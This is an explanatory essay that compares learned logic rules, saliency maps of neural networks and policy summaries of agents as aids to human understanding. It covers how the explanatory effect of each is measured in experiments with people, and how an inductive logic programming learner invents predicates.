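# Learned rules, interpretations of neural networks and summaries of agent behaviour: which explanations help people understand?

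## What kinds of explanation are being compared, and why?

In machine learning, a program learns a skill from examples or practice instead of following steps written by a programmer. The resulting system may work well but give its users little idea of how it works. Researchers have developed many ways to explain these systems to people, including three families of explanation that developed largely separately: rules that a learning program produces, interpretations that researchers compute from a trained neural network, and summaries of how an agent behaves. A simple experiment can test any of them. One group handles new cases after seeing the explanation, a comparable group handles the same cases without it, and the experimenter compares their scores.

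### One position, three explanations

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show all three. Two players take turns to mark a grid of nine squares, X going first, and whoever gets three marks in a line wins. Suppose the board looks like this, with X to move:

```
X | O | .
O | . | .
X | . | .
```

X can win by taking the bottom-right corner. That makes two threats, along the bottom row and along the diagonal, and O can block only one of them. Taking the centre also wins. Taking the top-right corner loses, because it makes only one threat, and O blocks it by taking the centre, which gives O two threats.

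Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, built a program, MIPlain, that learns to win this game and writes out what it has learned. Its rule for winning in two moves, with one variable renamed, is:

```
win_2(A,B) :- move(A,B), win_2_1(B).
win_2_1(B) :- number_of_pairs(B,x,2), number_of_pairs(B,o,0).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter stands for any board. A pair is two marks of one player in a line whose third square is empty. The rule means that X can win from board A if some move produces a board on which X has exactly two pairs and O has none. Anyone can check by counting that the bottom-right corner satisfies the rule. The top-right corner fails because it gives X only one pair.

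A symbolic learner is a program that learns from examples and states the result as explicit rules. MIPlain uses inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of symbolic learning in which the examples, background knowledge and learned rules are all written in logic. A predicate is a named property or relation, such as `move`. The researchers supplied `move` and `number_of_pairs`, and the learner created `win_2_1` itself, a step known as predicate invention. The name `win_2_1` doesn't describe the predicate's meaning, so readers have to work out from the definition that it means something like "X has a double threat and O has none".

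A logic program is a collection of such rules together with facts. To run it, a user asks a question and the computer looks for a derivation. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues give a small example in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. One rule makes every father a `p1`, another makes every mother a `p1`, and a third makes the `p1` of a `p1` a `p`. John is therefore a `p` of Harry, and `p` means "grandparent". A patient person can work through every step of the derivation by hand.

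Neural networks offer nothing comparable to read. A network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs are close to the desired ones. A network for noughts and crosses might take in nine numbers, one for each square, and put out nine more, each a score for one move. It may play perfectly even if no part of it is recognisable as the definition of a pair.

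Explaining such a network requires a post-hoc interpretation, which is computed after training. One common kind is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Drawn over an image, the scores form a saliency map, which *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) describes as heatmap-like output highlighting the importance of different regions. One way to make a map is to change one piece of the input at a time, rerun the network, and record how much the output changes. *Explain Your Move* (2019) applies a method of this kind to programs that play chess, Go and Atari games.

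In the position above, such a map for a network that prefers the bottom-right corner would probably highlight both X corners, because erasing either X destroys one of the two threats. It might also highlight the O on the left edge, because without it X could win at once by playing there, and a good network would switch to that square. The map would show that these three squares matter, but viewers would have to work out for themselves that two build the threats and one blocks an immediate win.

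The third kind of explanation concerns an agent, meaning a program that takes a series of actions in some environment. In reinforcement learning, the agent picks an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Its policy is the mapping from states to actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) represents a deterministic policy as a function π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy gives each possible action a probability. Ai and colleagues name MENACE, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the British researcher Donald Michie described in 1963, as the earliest reinforcement learning system. It consisted of matchboxes, one for each board position, filled with beads that stood for moves. Its policy was the full set of boxes, so although anyone could open a box and look at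 the beads for one position, it would still have been hard to say how MENACE played overall.

A policy summary deals with this by showing a small selection of the agent's behaviour. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare it to the films that sports scouting agencies cut from a player's games. Their algorithm picks out important states, those in which different actions lead to substantially different outcomes, and shows a stretch of play around each. They give the example of driving, where missing a turn in a city matters little if the next turn gets the car there at about the same time, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay. A summary of noughts and crosses would rarely include the opening move, since every opening leads to a draw if both sides play well. The position above would be a good candidate, because playing in one empty corner wins and playing in the other loses.

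The three kinds of explanation differ in what they give a person: a general statement, a weighting of the parts of one input, or a set of examples of behaviour. They do not correspond to three kinds of machine. A policy can take the form of a wall of matchboxes, a neural network or a list of rules, and the same game-playing network could be explained with both a saliency map and a film.

### Built-in and post-hoc, local and global

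Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning and found no consensus on how to classify the methods, but two distinctions recur. The first is between intrinsic explanations, where people can read the model itself, as they can a set of rules, and post-hoc explanations, which someone derives, after the learning phase, from a model that was not designed to be readable. The second is between local explanations, which cover a single decision, and global explanations, which cover the behaviour of the whole model or agent.

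Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, illustrate the difference in scope with an agent that recommends medical treatment. A local explanation might explain why the agent prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient. A global summary might show patients in various conditions and the treatment the agent would assign to each. They also note that a local explanation looks back at a decision already made, while a summary shows in advance what the agent is likely to do, when people can still decide whether and how to use it.

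By these definitions, MIPlain's rules are built-in and global, a saliency map is post-hoc and local, and a policy summary is post-hoc and global. These pairings are typical, but there are exceptions. A global rule gives a local explanation when someone applies it to one board. Rules can also be post-hoc. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) cites extracting logical rules that describe an agent's strategy as an example of global explanation. Saulières classes some feature attributions as policy summaries because researchers computed them over whole episodes of play instead of one state. An experiment that compares rules with saliency maps may therefore vary form, scope and origin at once, and if one does better, it can be hard to tell which of these was responsible.

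### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 Michie proposed standards for machine learning that covered the human reader as well as the machine's accuracy. Muggleton and colleagues set them out as follows:

- A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data.
- A strong learner does this and also provides its hypotheses in symbolic form.
- An ultra-strong learner does both and also teaches the hypothesis to a human, whose performance then rises above what the human would achieve by studying the training data alone.

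Most modern machine learning meets only the weak criterion. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, includes even AlphaGo, the Go program that defeated the strongest human players, in this group.

Restatements of Michie's criteria differ on whether they require symbolic form, which matters for any comparison of rules with saliency maps and films. *Learning to Play* requires a strong learner to provide hypotheses and explanations, but doesn't mention symbols. Muggleton and colleagues do require symbolic form, and their ultra-strong criterion includes the strong one. A saliency map or a film could therefore never meet their ultra-strong criterion, however much it taught people, though it could under the wording in *Learning to Play*. Only the last clause of Michie's idea, about human performance, applies to every kind of explanation.

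That clause also changes what counts as evidence. We can tell whether a learner meets the weak criterion from its accuracy on held-back data, and whether it meets the strong criterion by inspecting its output, but to show that it meets the ultra-strong criterion we have to test people. King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that this last criterion "turns explanation into an empirical question". On this view, a hypothesis is comprehensible only if people can in fact use it correctly, whether or not its developers call it interpretable.

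Explanations are compared with self-learning, in which people study the examples without help. This is a fairly demanding test, because someone who looks through a few solved positions of noughts and crosses will learn something unaided. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a later paper with almost the same title as Muggleton and colleagues', makes the comparison part of the definition, which requires that explanations measurably improve people's performance on cases outside the training sample, compared with self-learning.

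Muggleton and colleagues knew of no documented attempt to apply the ultra-strong criterion before their own, and they attribute this to the lack of a working definition of comprehension. Accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not, so the definitions of machine learning that took hold in the 1990s used only accuracy, which favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones. To measure comprehension, the researchers adapted a the kind of reading test used in schools, in which a child reads a short passage and answers questions on it, some of which require an inference. The share of correct answers measures comprehension. They replaced the passage with a logic program, and the puzzle about John and Harry is one of their sample questions. Using tests of this kind, they gave the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning.

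### The proposal to go beyond rules

Ai and colleagues defined explanatory effect as the mean accuracy of people who received an explanation minus that of people who learned by themselves, so an explanation can count as harmful as well as helpful. They restricted the measure to symbolic learners, but noted in a footnote that more general definitions are possible and might take into account post-hoc interpretations of neural networks and summaries of agents' policies. In their conclusion, they saw great potential in similar metrics beyond symbolic machine learning.

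The three-way comparison comes from this suggestion for later work, which included no definition or experimental design. Filling in the details takes more than replacing a rule with a picture, because the original measure assumes a target concept, such as "X can win in two moves", that a logic program defines exactly. That program supplies the correct answers when people face new cases. With a neural network, the correct answer could be either what is right in the game or what the network would do.

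### Learning the task and knowing the machine

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) make this ambiguity precise in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. They distinguish the task decision boundary f, which assigns the true answer to every input, from the model decision boundary g, which is the function the trained model computes. The model errs on an input x when f(x) ≠ g(x). A person may have an approximate idea of f, of g, or of where they differ, and the experimenter measures understanding by how often the person's answers match the function in question. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people and knew of no quantitative behavioural measure of understanding outside these three.

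A flawed network might play the top-right corner in the position above. A person learning the game should answer "bottom-right" or "centre", while a person learning about the network should answer "top-right". An explanation that made the network's bad habit plain would help people predict its move but might teach a beginner to make the same mistake, so it can raise one score and lower the other. If the network never errs, f and g coincide, and we cannot tell from a test on its moves which of the two a person has understood.

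Which score matters depends on who the explanation is for. According to Chen and colleagues, doctors, judges and loan officers mainly want to get better at the task itself. Patients tend to want the same. Defendants and loan applicants may care more about what the model does and where it goes wrong, since they may want to appeal its decision. Developers look for the model's errors to correct them, and auditors need to know whether its behaviour and its errors comply with the law.

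Michie's criterion requires the human pupil to become more skilled at the task. Amir and colleagues want policy summaries to help people choose between interchangeable systems, work alongside one (as a surgeon does with a surgical robot), or decide how much autonomy to give it. None of these uses requires the user to learn to do the agent's job. If a film shows viewers that an agent plays badly in a certain kind of position, it has served its purpose, even if the viewers play no better than before.

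The two aims also call for different control groups. For a learned rule, the natural control is the set of examples the learner worked from. For an agent, it is unedited footage, which Amir and Amir point out can be a poor way to learn. Much of it is uninteresting, like an hour of a self-driving car stuck in traffic, and people may give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens. A summary video that beats unedited footage may therefore have passed an easier test than a rule that beats a well-chosen set of solved positions, even if both raise scores by the same amount.

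## How is the effect of an explanation on understanding measured?

### Comprehensibility and explanatory effect

Muggleton and colleagues define the comprehensibility of a program P to a population S as the mean accuracy with which people from S, after studying P briefly, can use it to classify new cases without looking at it again. The new cases are a random sample from the program's domain, so remembering the answers to particular examples helps little, but people do have to remember the rule.

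The definition leaves open how long "briefly" is. The researchers recorded how long people spent on each program, expecting them to take longer over programs they didn't understand, and in a trial with 78 students longer times did go with lower scores. The correlation was only −0.38, though, so study time is a poor substitute for the test. (The students also saw the rules a second time, beside the first question, which is a little more generous than the definition allows.)

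A high score may still be no better than what people would have achieved from the examples alone. Ai and colleagues measure the difference:

E_ex = C_ex(D, H, M(E)) − C(D, H, E)

- D is the logic program that defines the target concept and so supplies the correct answers.
- H is a group of people.
- E is a set of examples.
- M is a symbolic learning algorithm, and M(E) is the theory it learns from E.
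- C_ex(D, H, M(E)) is people's mean accuracy on new cases after they briefly study an explanation based on M(E).
- C(D, H, E) is their mean accuracy after they study the examples by themselves.
- E_ex is the explanatory effect.

If people average 80% with the explanation and 65% without it, E_ex is 0.15. The theory is beneficial to the group H if E_ex is above zero, harmful if it is below zero, and has no observable effect if it is zero. The label depends on the group as well as the theory, so the same rules could be beneficial to programmers and harmful to children.

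If the definition is taken literally, one lucky guess could make a theory count as beneficial. The 2025 paper *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* treats a positive E_ex as necessary but not sufficient, and also requires appropriate statistical tests. Even then, a trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, addressed this by deciding in advance that a fall in accuracy of 10 percentage points would matter, which in their trial meant two more errors in 20 answers. For each pair of groups, they tested whether there was any fall and whether they could rule out one that large. In one comparison, they could neither establish a fall nor rule out one of 10 points. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. The label "no observable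 effect" would apply both to this inconclusive result and to a trial that had ruled out any effect large enough to matter.

### A version for any explanation and any score

Nothing in the subtraction depends on logic. Ai, in *Effects of machine-learned logic theories on human comprehension in machine-human teaching*, a doctoral thesis from 2023, already described the measure as suitable for explanations regardless of their representation. The 2025 paper puts this into the formula:

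E_ex = τ_ex(D, H₂, M(E)) − τ_h(D, H₁, E)

D can now be any function, and E is a set of its inputs paired with their outputs. H₁ and H₂ are non-overlapping random samples of similar size from the population H. H₁ studies the examples in E, and H₂ studies what M produces, which may be a program, a text or a picture. τ_h is the mean performance of H₁ on new cases, and τ_ex is the mean performance of H₂.

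The researchers wrote "performance" instead of "accuracy" because some answers are better than others without being simply right or wrong. In their trial, people chose where to make the first test on a faulty circuit. Suppose the fault could be in any of eight places, all equally likely. The best test splits them four and four, since either result then halves the search. If p is the share of places in the smaller group, the expected information from a test is:

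H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A test that splits the places evenly scores 1, one that splits them two and six scores about 0.81, and one that can't separate them scores 0. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best test available in each circuit scored 1. Under plain accuracy, the two-and-six split would have counted as wrong, the same as a test that separates nothing.

D can be any function, including the one a trained model computes. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, f gives the true answers and g gives the model's answers. Setting D to f measures how much better people get at the task, and setting D to g measures how much better they get at predicting the model. Researchers who study neural networks have mostly measured the second, and they call a model simulatable if people can predict its behaviour.

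### Forward and counterfactual simulation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two tests of this ability. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the model's output and works out how the input would have to change to produce a different output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) changed the second test because open-ended answers are hard to collect in large numbers. In this version, the experimenter edits the input and the person predicts the model's new output.

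Their forward test had four stages. Students studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, its true label and the model's prediction, and predicted the model's output for an edited version of that input. They then repeated the prediction after seeing an explanation of the model's original prediction. One item was a film review that read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model had classed as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers", among other changes, and students had to judge whether the model would still class it as positive, which it did.

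*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives the counterfactual test in symbols. A model M gives the answer y = M(x) to an input x, e is an explanation of that answer, and x_cf is the edited input. A predictor P makes two guesses at M(x_cf):

ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x_cf)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x_cf)

The two guesses differ only in e, so any gain in accuracy from the first to the second is due to e. P can be a person or a language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both. Language models are much easier to test in bulk, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cautions that they can make their predictions without using the explanation. If a language model can already work out the likely answer from the question, its score is weak evidence of how much e would help a human reader.

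A high forward score shows that people can anticipate the model on inputs like those in the test, but not how they do it. They may know the subject and assume that the model is right. For this reason, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird recognition, counts matches with the model separately from correct identifications. A person can identify the bird correctly but fail to match the model, or the other way round.

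Baer and colleagues ruled this out by using an artificial task in which knowledge of the world was no help. Their 200 participants saw wavy curves with a coloured overlay and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each curve A or B. The label depended on whether one short stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley. Similar peaks and valleys occurred all along the curve, so people needed the overlay to find the right stretch. Of the 51 people whose overlay was fully correct, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. When those 23 were asked afterwards what pattern the AI used, only 12 described it correctly, while nine described something else and two reported no pattern. The researchers acknowledge that some of the other 11 may have understood the pattern but been unable to put it into words.

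Trials of learned rules have tested separately whether people can use a rule and whether they can state it. In Muggleton and colleagues' trial, students who gave the wrong name to the "grandparent" relation still answered an average of 5.0 of 7 questions about it correctly, compared with 6.6 for those who named it correctly. Ai and colleagues graded players' written reasons for their moves from 0 to 4. "This move gives me a pair" earned a 1, while a 4 required the player to explain why the move works, for instance that the opponent can block only one of two pairs.

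A high counterfactual score shows that people know how the model responds to particular changes to a case they have already seen, but they may still be unable to predict its output on unfamiliar cases. The explanation also stays on the screen during the test, so people don't have to remember it. Hase and Bansal also concede that many of their edited film reviews are worded unlike any real review.

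### Matching a summary to an agent

A single prediction is a poor test of a policy summary, because the summary covers too much behaviour. *From Actions to Words* (2025) used a matching task instead. Participants received a summary of an agent that had to find a key and unlock a door. The summary was either a text written by a language model or a film made with a version of HIGHLIGHTS. Participants then watched three clips of about 20 seconds, each showing a different agent, and picked the one the summary described. Someone guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

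A correct match shows that the summary conveyed something that sets the agent apart from the other two, but how much it shows depends on how similar the agents are. One of the agents acted at random and earned practically no reward, so viewers could recognise it by noticing that it made no progress. They could match every summary correctly and still be unable to predict what any agent would do next. Two cautious agents with different weaknesses would make a much harder test, and probably a more useful one for somebody choosing between them.

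### Ratings

It is much easier to ask people whether an explanation was clear, complete or satisfying. In the same study, 192 people rated the texts far above the films, and 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent's behaviour. But how often people matched the right agent did not differ significantly between texts and films on any of the three questions.

Baer and colleagues found a similar gap. When the overlay covered only 55% of the decisive stretch, people predicted the AI correctly 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance, but 37% agreed that they understood how it worked. Across the whole trial, the five ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with accuracy (0.24 at most). Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that ratings predicted correct answers. In the 2025 trial, explanations that language-model judges had rated highly gave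 people no advantage over self-learning.

Ratings also depend on the task people are given. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photographs of meals with a simulated AI's explanations of its judgements about their fat content. Some explanations showed similar meals and others listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. People who had to predict the AI's decision preferred and trusted the explanations that showed similar meals. People who had to judge the fat content themselves, with the AI's advice, preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, although they were better at spotting the AI's errors when shown similar meals. The researchers suggest that a prediction task forces people to pay attention to the AI and its explanation, which they may not do when making their own decision.

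A high rating is weak evidence that people have understood an explanation. It is still useful when they are free to ignore the explanation, because it is evidence that they like it and may be willing to use it.

### When one score rises and the other falls

An invented numerical example illustrates the conflict between predicting a flawed model and doing the task well. Suppose that in some forest a mushroom is poisonous exactly when its gills are white, but a network trained on photographs has learned to call a mushroom poisonous exactly when its cap is red. Two groups study the same dozen photographs, each shown with its true label and the network's answer. One group also gets saliency maps, which highlight the cap in every photograph.

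The test has 40 new photographs, ten for each combination of red or brown cap and white or brown gills. The network is right on 20 of them and wrong on the other 20. Everyone answers two questions about each photograph, and the average scores are:

| Question | Without maps | With maps | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What will the network answer? | 24 of 40 | 36 of 40 | +0.30 |
| Is the mushroom poisonous? | 28 of 40 | 22 of 40 | −0.15 |

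The maps have made the network much easier to predict, but they have also led some people to believe that red caps are a sign of poison. Suppose that both groups average 18 out of 20 on either question for the photographs the network gets right. Both effects then come entirely from the 20 it gets wrong. Someone who realised that the network was relying on the wrong part could do well on both questions, so the harm isn't inevitable. But a researcher would report a success after asking only the first question, and a harmful explanation after asking only the second.

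Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found something similar with real people. In their first experiment, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a simple formula that added up the value of each feature. Some could see the formula and others only its output. People who saw a formula with just two features were the best at predicting its output. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overestimated the price of an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. But people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

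In a later experiment the researchers pointed out which apartments were unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared. This suggests that people had been too busy with the formula to notice the unusual apartments. They don't seem to have learned a false lesson about bathrooms, as the mushroom pickers did about caps. These participants could also see the model's price when they gave their own, so the experiment measured how well people decide with a model's help, not what they can do once the model and its explanation are gone.

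### Controls

The baseline should differ from the test condition only in leaving out the explanation. Every group in Baer and colleagues' trial had an overlay, so the results show that accurate overlays work better than inaccurate ones but not whether overlays help at all. Buçinca and colleagues included two baselines in their decision task, one with no AI and one in which the AI gave advice without explaining it. Only a comparison with the second separates the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

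Hase and Bansal used each student's earlier answers as the baseline and attributed any improvement to the explanations. But the students also saw the examples a second time and answered the same questions again, which might have helped a little even without the explanations. Ai and colleagues avoided this problem by testing two groups before and after training. Both groups saw the correct answers to the training positions, but only one also saw explanations.

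The test items also have to be different from the explained ones, because people could otherwise read the answer off the explanation. LIME, a widely used feature attribution method, fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one input, and the explanation usually reveals what the model predicted. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same items for explanation and testing.

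Balance between the model's right and wrong answers matters because good models are usually right. If red caps and white gills went together in nine mushrooms out of ten, a random sample of 40 photographs would contain only about four that the network got wrong. Somebody who knew all about mushrooms and nothing about the network would predict its answers correctly 90% of the time. The effects in the table would shrink to a fifth, +0.06 and −0.03, and a small trial could easily miss them. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of right and wrong predictions of each class, and chose the edited inputs so that the model's prediction changed half the time.

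People should also have to answer every question. Suppose an explanation settles only 5 of 40 yes-or-no cases. Someone who may skip the others can score 100% on the questions they answer, while someone who has to guess will average about 56% over all 40. Muggleton and colleagues allowed "don't know", but their score was the number of correct answers, so skipping couldn't raise it. They excluded six students who chose "don't know" more than half the time, which probably raised the average, since the program is likely to have helped those students least.

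Random assignment keeps the more able or motivated people from ending up in one group, but it works well only with large groups. Hase and Bansal randomly assigned students to ten combinations of data and explanation method until each combination had at least three complete tests, then gave the remaining students a single method. With so few people per combination, ability could still differ greatly between them by chance, which is a good reason to test everyone before the explanation as well as after it.

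An early test also shows whether people have room to improve. Many adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so an explanation cannot raise their scores. Ai and colleagues therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players win by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The winning lines are the same as in noughts and crosses, but few people would recognise them.

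## How does a symbolic learner arrive at rules, and have people learned from them?

### The learning problem

An ILP learner starts from three sets of statements. The background knowledge B contains what the learner can take for granted. The positive examples E⁺ are cases where the target relation holds, and the negative examples E⁻ are cases where it doesn't. The learner searches for a hypothesis H, a set of rules that meets two conditions:

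- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻

The sign ⊨ means "entails". Every positive example must follow from the background knowledge and the new rules together, and no negative example may follow from them. Real data contain mistakes, so *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) relaxes the goal to entailing as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

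Here is part of a family tree that Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues used in their trials:

```
father(jake,alice).    mother(matilda,alice).
father(jake,john).     mother(matilda,john).
mother(alice,ted).     father(john,harry).
```

Suppose the learner has to define `grandparent/2` (the 2 is the number of arguments). The positive examples are that Jake and Matilda are each a grandparent of Ted and of Harry. The negative examples are that Jake is not a grandparent of Alice, and Ted is not a grandparent of Jake. A hypothesis that repeated the four positive examples would cover all of them and none of the negative ones, but it could not identify any other grandparents in the family. A learner therefore needs further guidance, such as limits on the form of the rules or a preference for short programs.

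Decision trees and rule lists are simpler relatives of logic programs. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about a case, with a label at the end of each branch. A rule list is an ordered list of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the label. Both usually work from a table with one row for each case and a fixed set of columns. They can easily express "short, with few spines", but not "a parent of a parent" unless somebody adds a column for it. Cropper and Dumančić point out that a table would need n³ columns to hold the whole addition relation for n numbers, while a logic program can state that relation in one line.

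### From templates to rules

Without restrictions, there are infinitely many programs to search through. Meta-interpretive learning narrows the search by having the user supply templates, called meta-rules, for the rules that the program may contain. Muggleton, Lin and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2015), in *Meta-interpretive learning of higher-order dyadic datalog*, describe the method and a system called Metagol that implements it. The game learners MIGO and MIPlain use the same method. Three of the templates are:

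- Base, `P(x,y) :- Q(x,y)`: one relation holds between x and y if another does.
- Chain, `P(x,y) :- Q(x,z), R(z,y)`: a third person, z, links x to y.
- TailRec, `P(x,y) :- Q(x,z), P(z,y)`: z again links x to y, but the second link is the relation being defined.

P, Q and R are slots for predicates, and x, y and z stand for people. Metagol tries to prove each positive example in turn. An ordinary logic program can use only the rules it already has, but Metagol can also use a template, choosing predicates for the slots and recording each choice. Once it has proved every example, it puts the recorded choices into the templates to produce the learned program.

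For the family above, the search could go like this:

1. The first example is `grandparent(jake,ted)`. No fact states this, so the learner tries Chain with P = `grandparent`. It now needs a person z and two predicates such that Q(jake,z) and R(z,ted) are both true.
2. Alice fits, since Jake is her father and she is Ted's mother. The learner records Q = `father` and R = `mother`, which gives the rule "X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of someone who is the mother of Y".
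3. This rule doesn't cover the other three examples. Matilda is Ted's mother's mother, Jake is Harry's father's father, and Matilda is Harry's father's mother. Each needs a rule of its own, so the learner ends up with four.

Alternatively, the learner can fill Q and R with a predicate that doesn't exist yet. It calls this predicate `p1` and records Chain with `grandparent`, `p1` and `p1`. It then has to prove `p1(jake,alice)`, which it can do with Base and `father`, and `p1(alice,ted)`, which it can do with Base and `mother`. The program is now:

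```
grandparent(A,B) :- p1(A,C), p1(C,B).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

The other three examples follow from these rules without any further choices. The learner has invented the parent relation, which is not in the background knowledge. Metagol searches for the program with the fewest rules, so it chooses this one over the version with four.

The learner also needs the negative examples. With the TailRec template, it could define "ancestor", which also covers all four positive examples. But that definition would make Jake a grandparent of his daughter Alice, so the learner has to reject it.

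The same procedure can learn the ancestor relation from very little data. In Muggleton, Lin and Tamaddoni-Nezhad's example, the learner is given only that Jake is an ancestor of Bob and that Alice is an ancestor of Jane. The background knowledge doesn't include Bob's or Jane's father. The learner invents a predicate, `p1`, defines ancestor in terms of it, and assumes that Ted is the father of both.

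*Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021), a survey with almost the same title as Cropper and Dumančić's, compares predicate invention to the way programmers write helper functions to avoid repetition and make code easier to read. Predicate invention is hard to automate, partly because it is unclear how many arguments a new predicate should take and in what order. The templates settle this in advance, since every slot in Chain takes exactly two arguments. They also keep each rule short, with at most two conditions after the "if". The learned rules are therefore readable partly because of the templates people chose.

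### How much text an invented predicate saves

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues measure a program's textual complexity by counting every occurrence of a predicate, function symbol or variable. Brackets and commas don't count, so `father(X,Z)` has a complexity of 3.

Without the parent relation, the grandparent program has four rules, one for each combination of father and mother. Each rule contains three expressions of this kind, so the total is 4 × 3 × 3 = 36. With the parent relation, the main rule comes to 9 and the two rules that define `p1` come to 6 each, so the total is 21.

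The reduction in complexity grows quickly with the number of generations. Without the parent relation, `p1`, great-grandparent needs eight rules of four expressions each, for a complexity of 8 × 4 × 3 = 96. With `p1`, it needs one rule with a complexity of 12 and the same two definitions, for a total of 24. In general, a relation that spans n generations has a complexity of 2ⁿ × 3(n + 1) without `p1` and 3(n + 1) + 12 with it. For four generations, `p1` reduces the complexity from 240 to 27.

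An invented predicate can also make a program longer. Grandfather needs only two rules without `p1`, for a total length of 18. Adding `p1` raises the total to 21, because its definition adds more length than it saves elsewhere.

### Could students read the rules?

Cropper and Dumančić write that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues had already tested how well people read them. *How does predicate invention affect human comprehensibility?* (Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, 2017) first reported the experiment. The participants were cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all taken a course in Prolog, a widely used logic programming language. The analysis covered 78 of them.

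Each student studied four programs, always in the same order: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The target relation was called `p` every time. The researchers varied three things:

- Some students saw public names, meaning names they already knew, such as `father` and `mother`. Others saw private names, `q1` and `q2`, with two-letter codes in place of the people.
- Each student saw two of the programs with the invented predicate `p1` and two without it.
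- Some students had to suggest a meaningful name for `p` before they answered the seven questions about it, and others had to do so afterwards.

Whether a name is public or private depends on the reader. Cropper and Dumančić describe a learned rule that ranks two drugs partly by the flexibility and polarisability of the chemical groups attached to them. Those names would be public for a medicinal chemist but private for most other people.

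Students who saw public names had higher average scores on all four programs. The difference was statistically significant only for grandfather, where the estimated gain was 1.55 points out of 7 and depended on whether the program used `p1`. For great-grandparent, the estimated gain was 1.12 points, with a p-value of 0.069.

Students who worked out what `p` meant also did better. The table shows each program's complexity and the scores. The last column is an average over all 78 students, calculated from the published group means.

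| Program | Complexity without `p1` | Complexity with `p1` | Students who named it correctly | Mean score, correct name | Mean score, incorrect name | Mean score, all students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 | 4.2 |

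Five of the seven questions were true or false, and the other two had four possible answers, not counting "don't know". Someone who guessed every time would average 3.0 correct answers. Students who gave ancestor the wrong name therefore did no better than guessing.

These figures don't show that finding a name helps people to use a program. A student who understands the program well will probably both name it and answer the questions correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that doing well on the questions may help people recognise the relation. They had expected students to do better when asked for a name first, because anyone who knows that `p` means "grandparent" can look at the family tree and ignore the rules. In general, those students did no better.

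The evidence for invented predicates is weaker still. The researchers expected the largest benefit for great-grandparent, where `p1` cuts the text by three quarters. They found a benefit only among students who had private names and answered the questions before naming the relation, with an estimated gain of 1.59 points (p = 0.09). If the groups were about equal in size, roughly ten students saw each version, so the result could easily be due to chance. For ancestor, students with private names did best without the invented predicate.

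A predicate such as `p1` shortens the text, but the reader has to work out what it means and remember it. This may be why shorter programs aren't always easier to understand. The 2025 paper *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* tries to remove this difficulty by using language models to give such predicates intuitive names.

Length is also a poor guide to which of the four relations people find hard. Great-grandparent had by far the longest version and the highest average score, while ancestor was fairly short and had the lowest. Ancestor is recursive (its definition refers to itself), and the researchers chose it as a short but mentally demanding program. But ancestor always came last, so students may have been tired or bored by then, and practice on the two similar programs before great-grandparent may have raised its scores.

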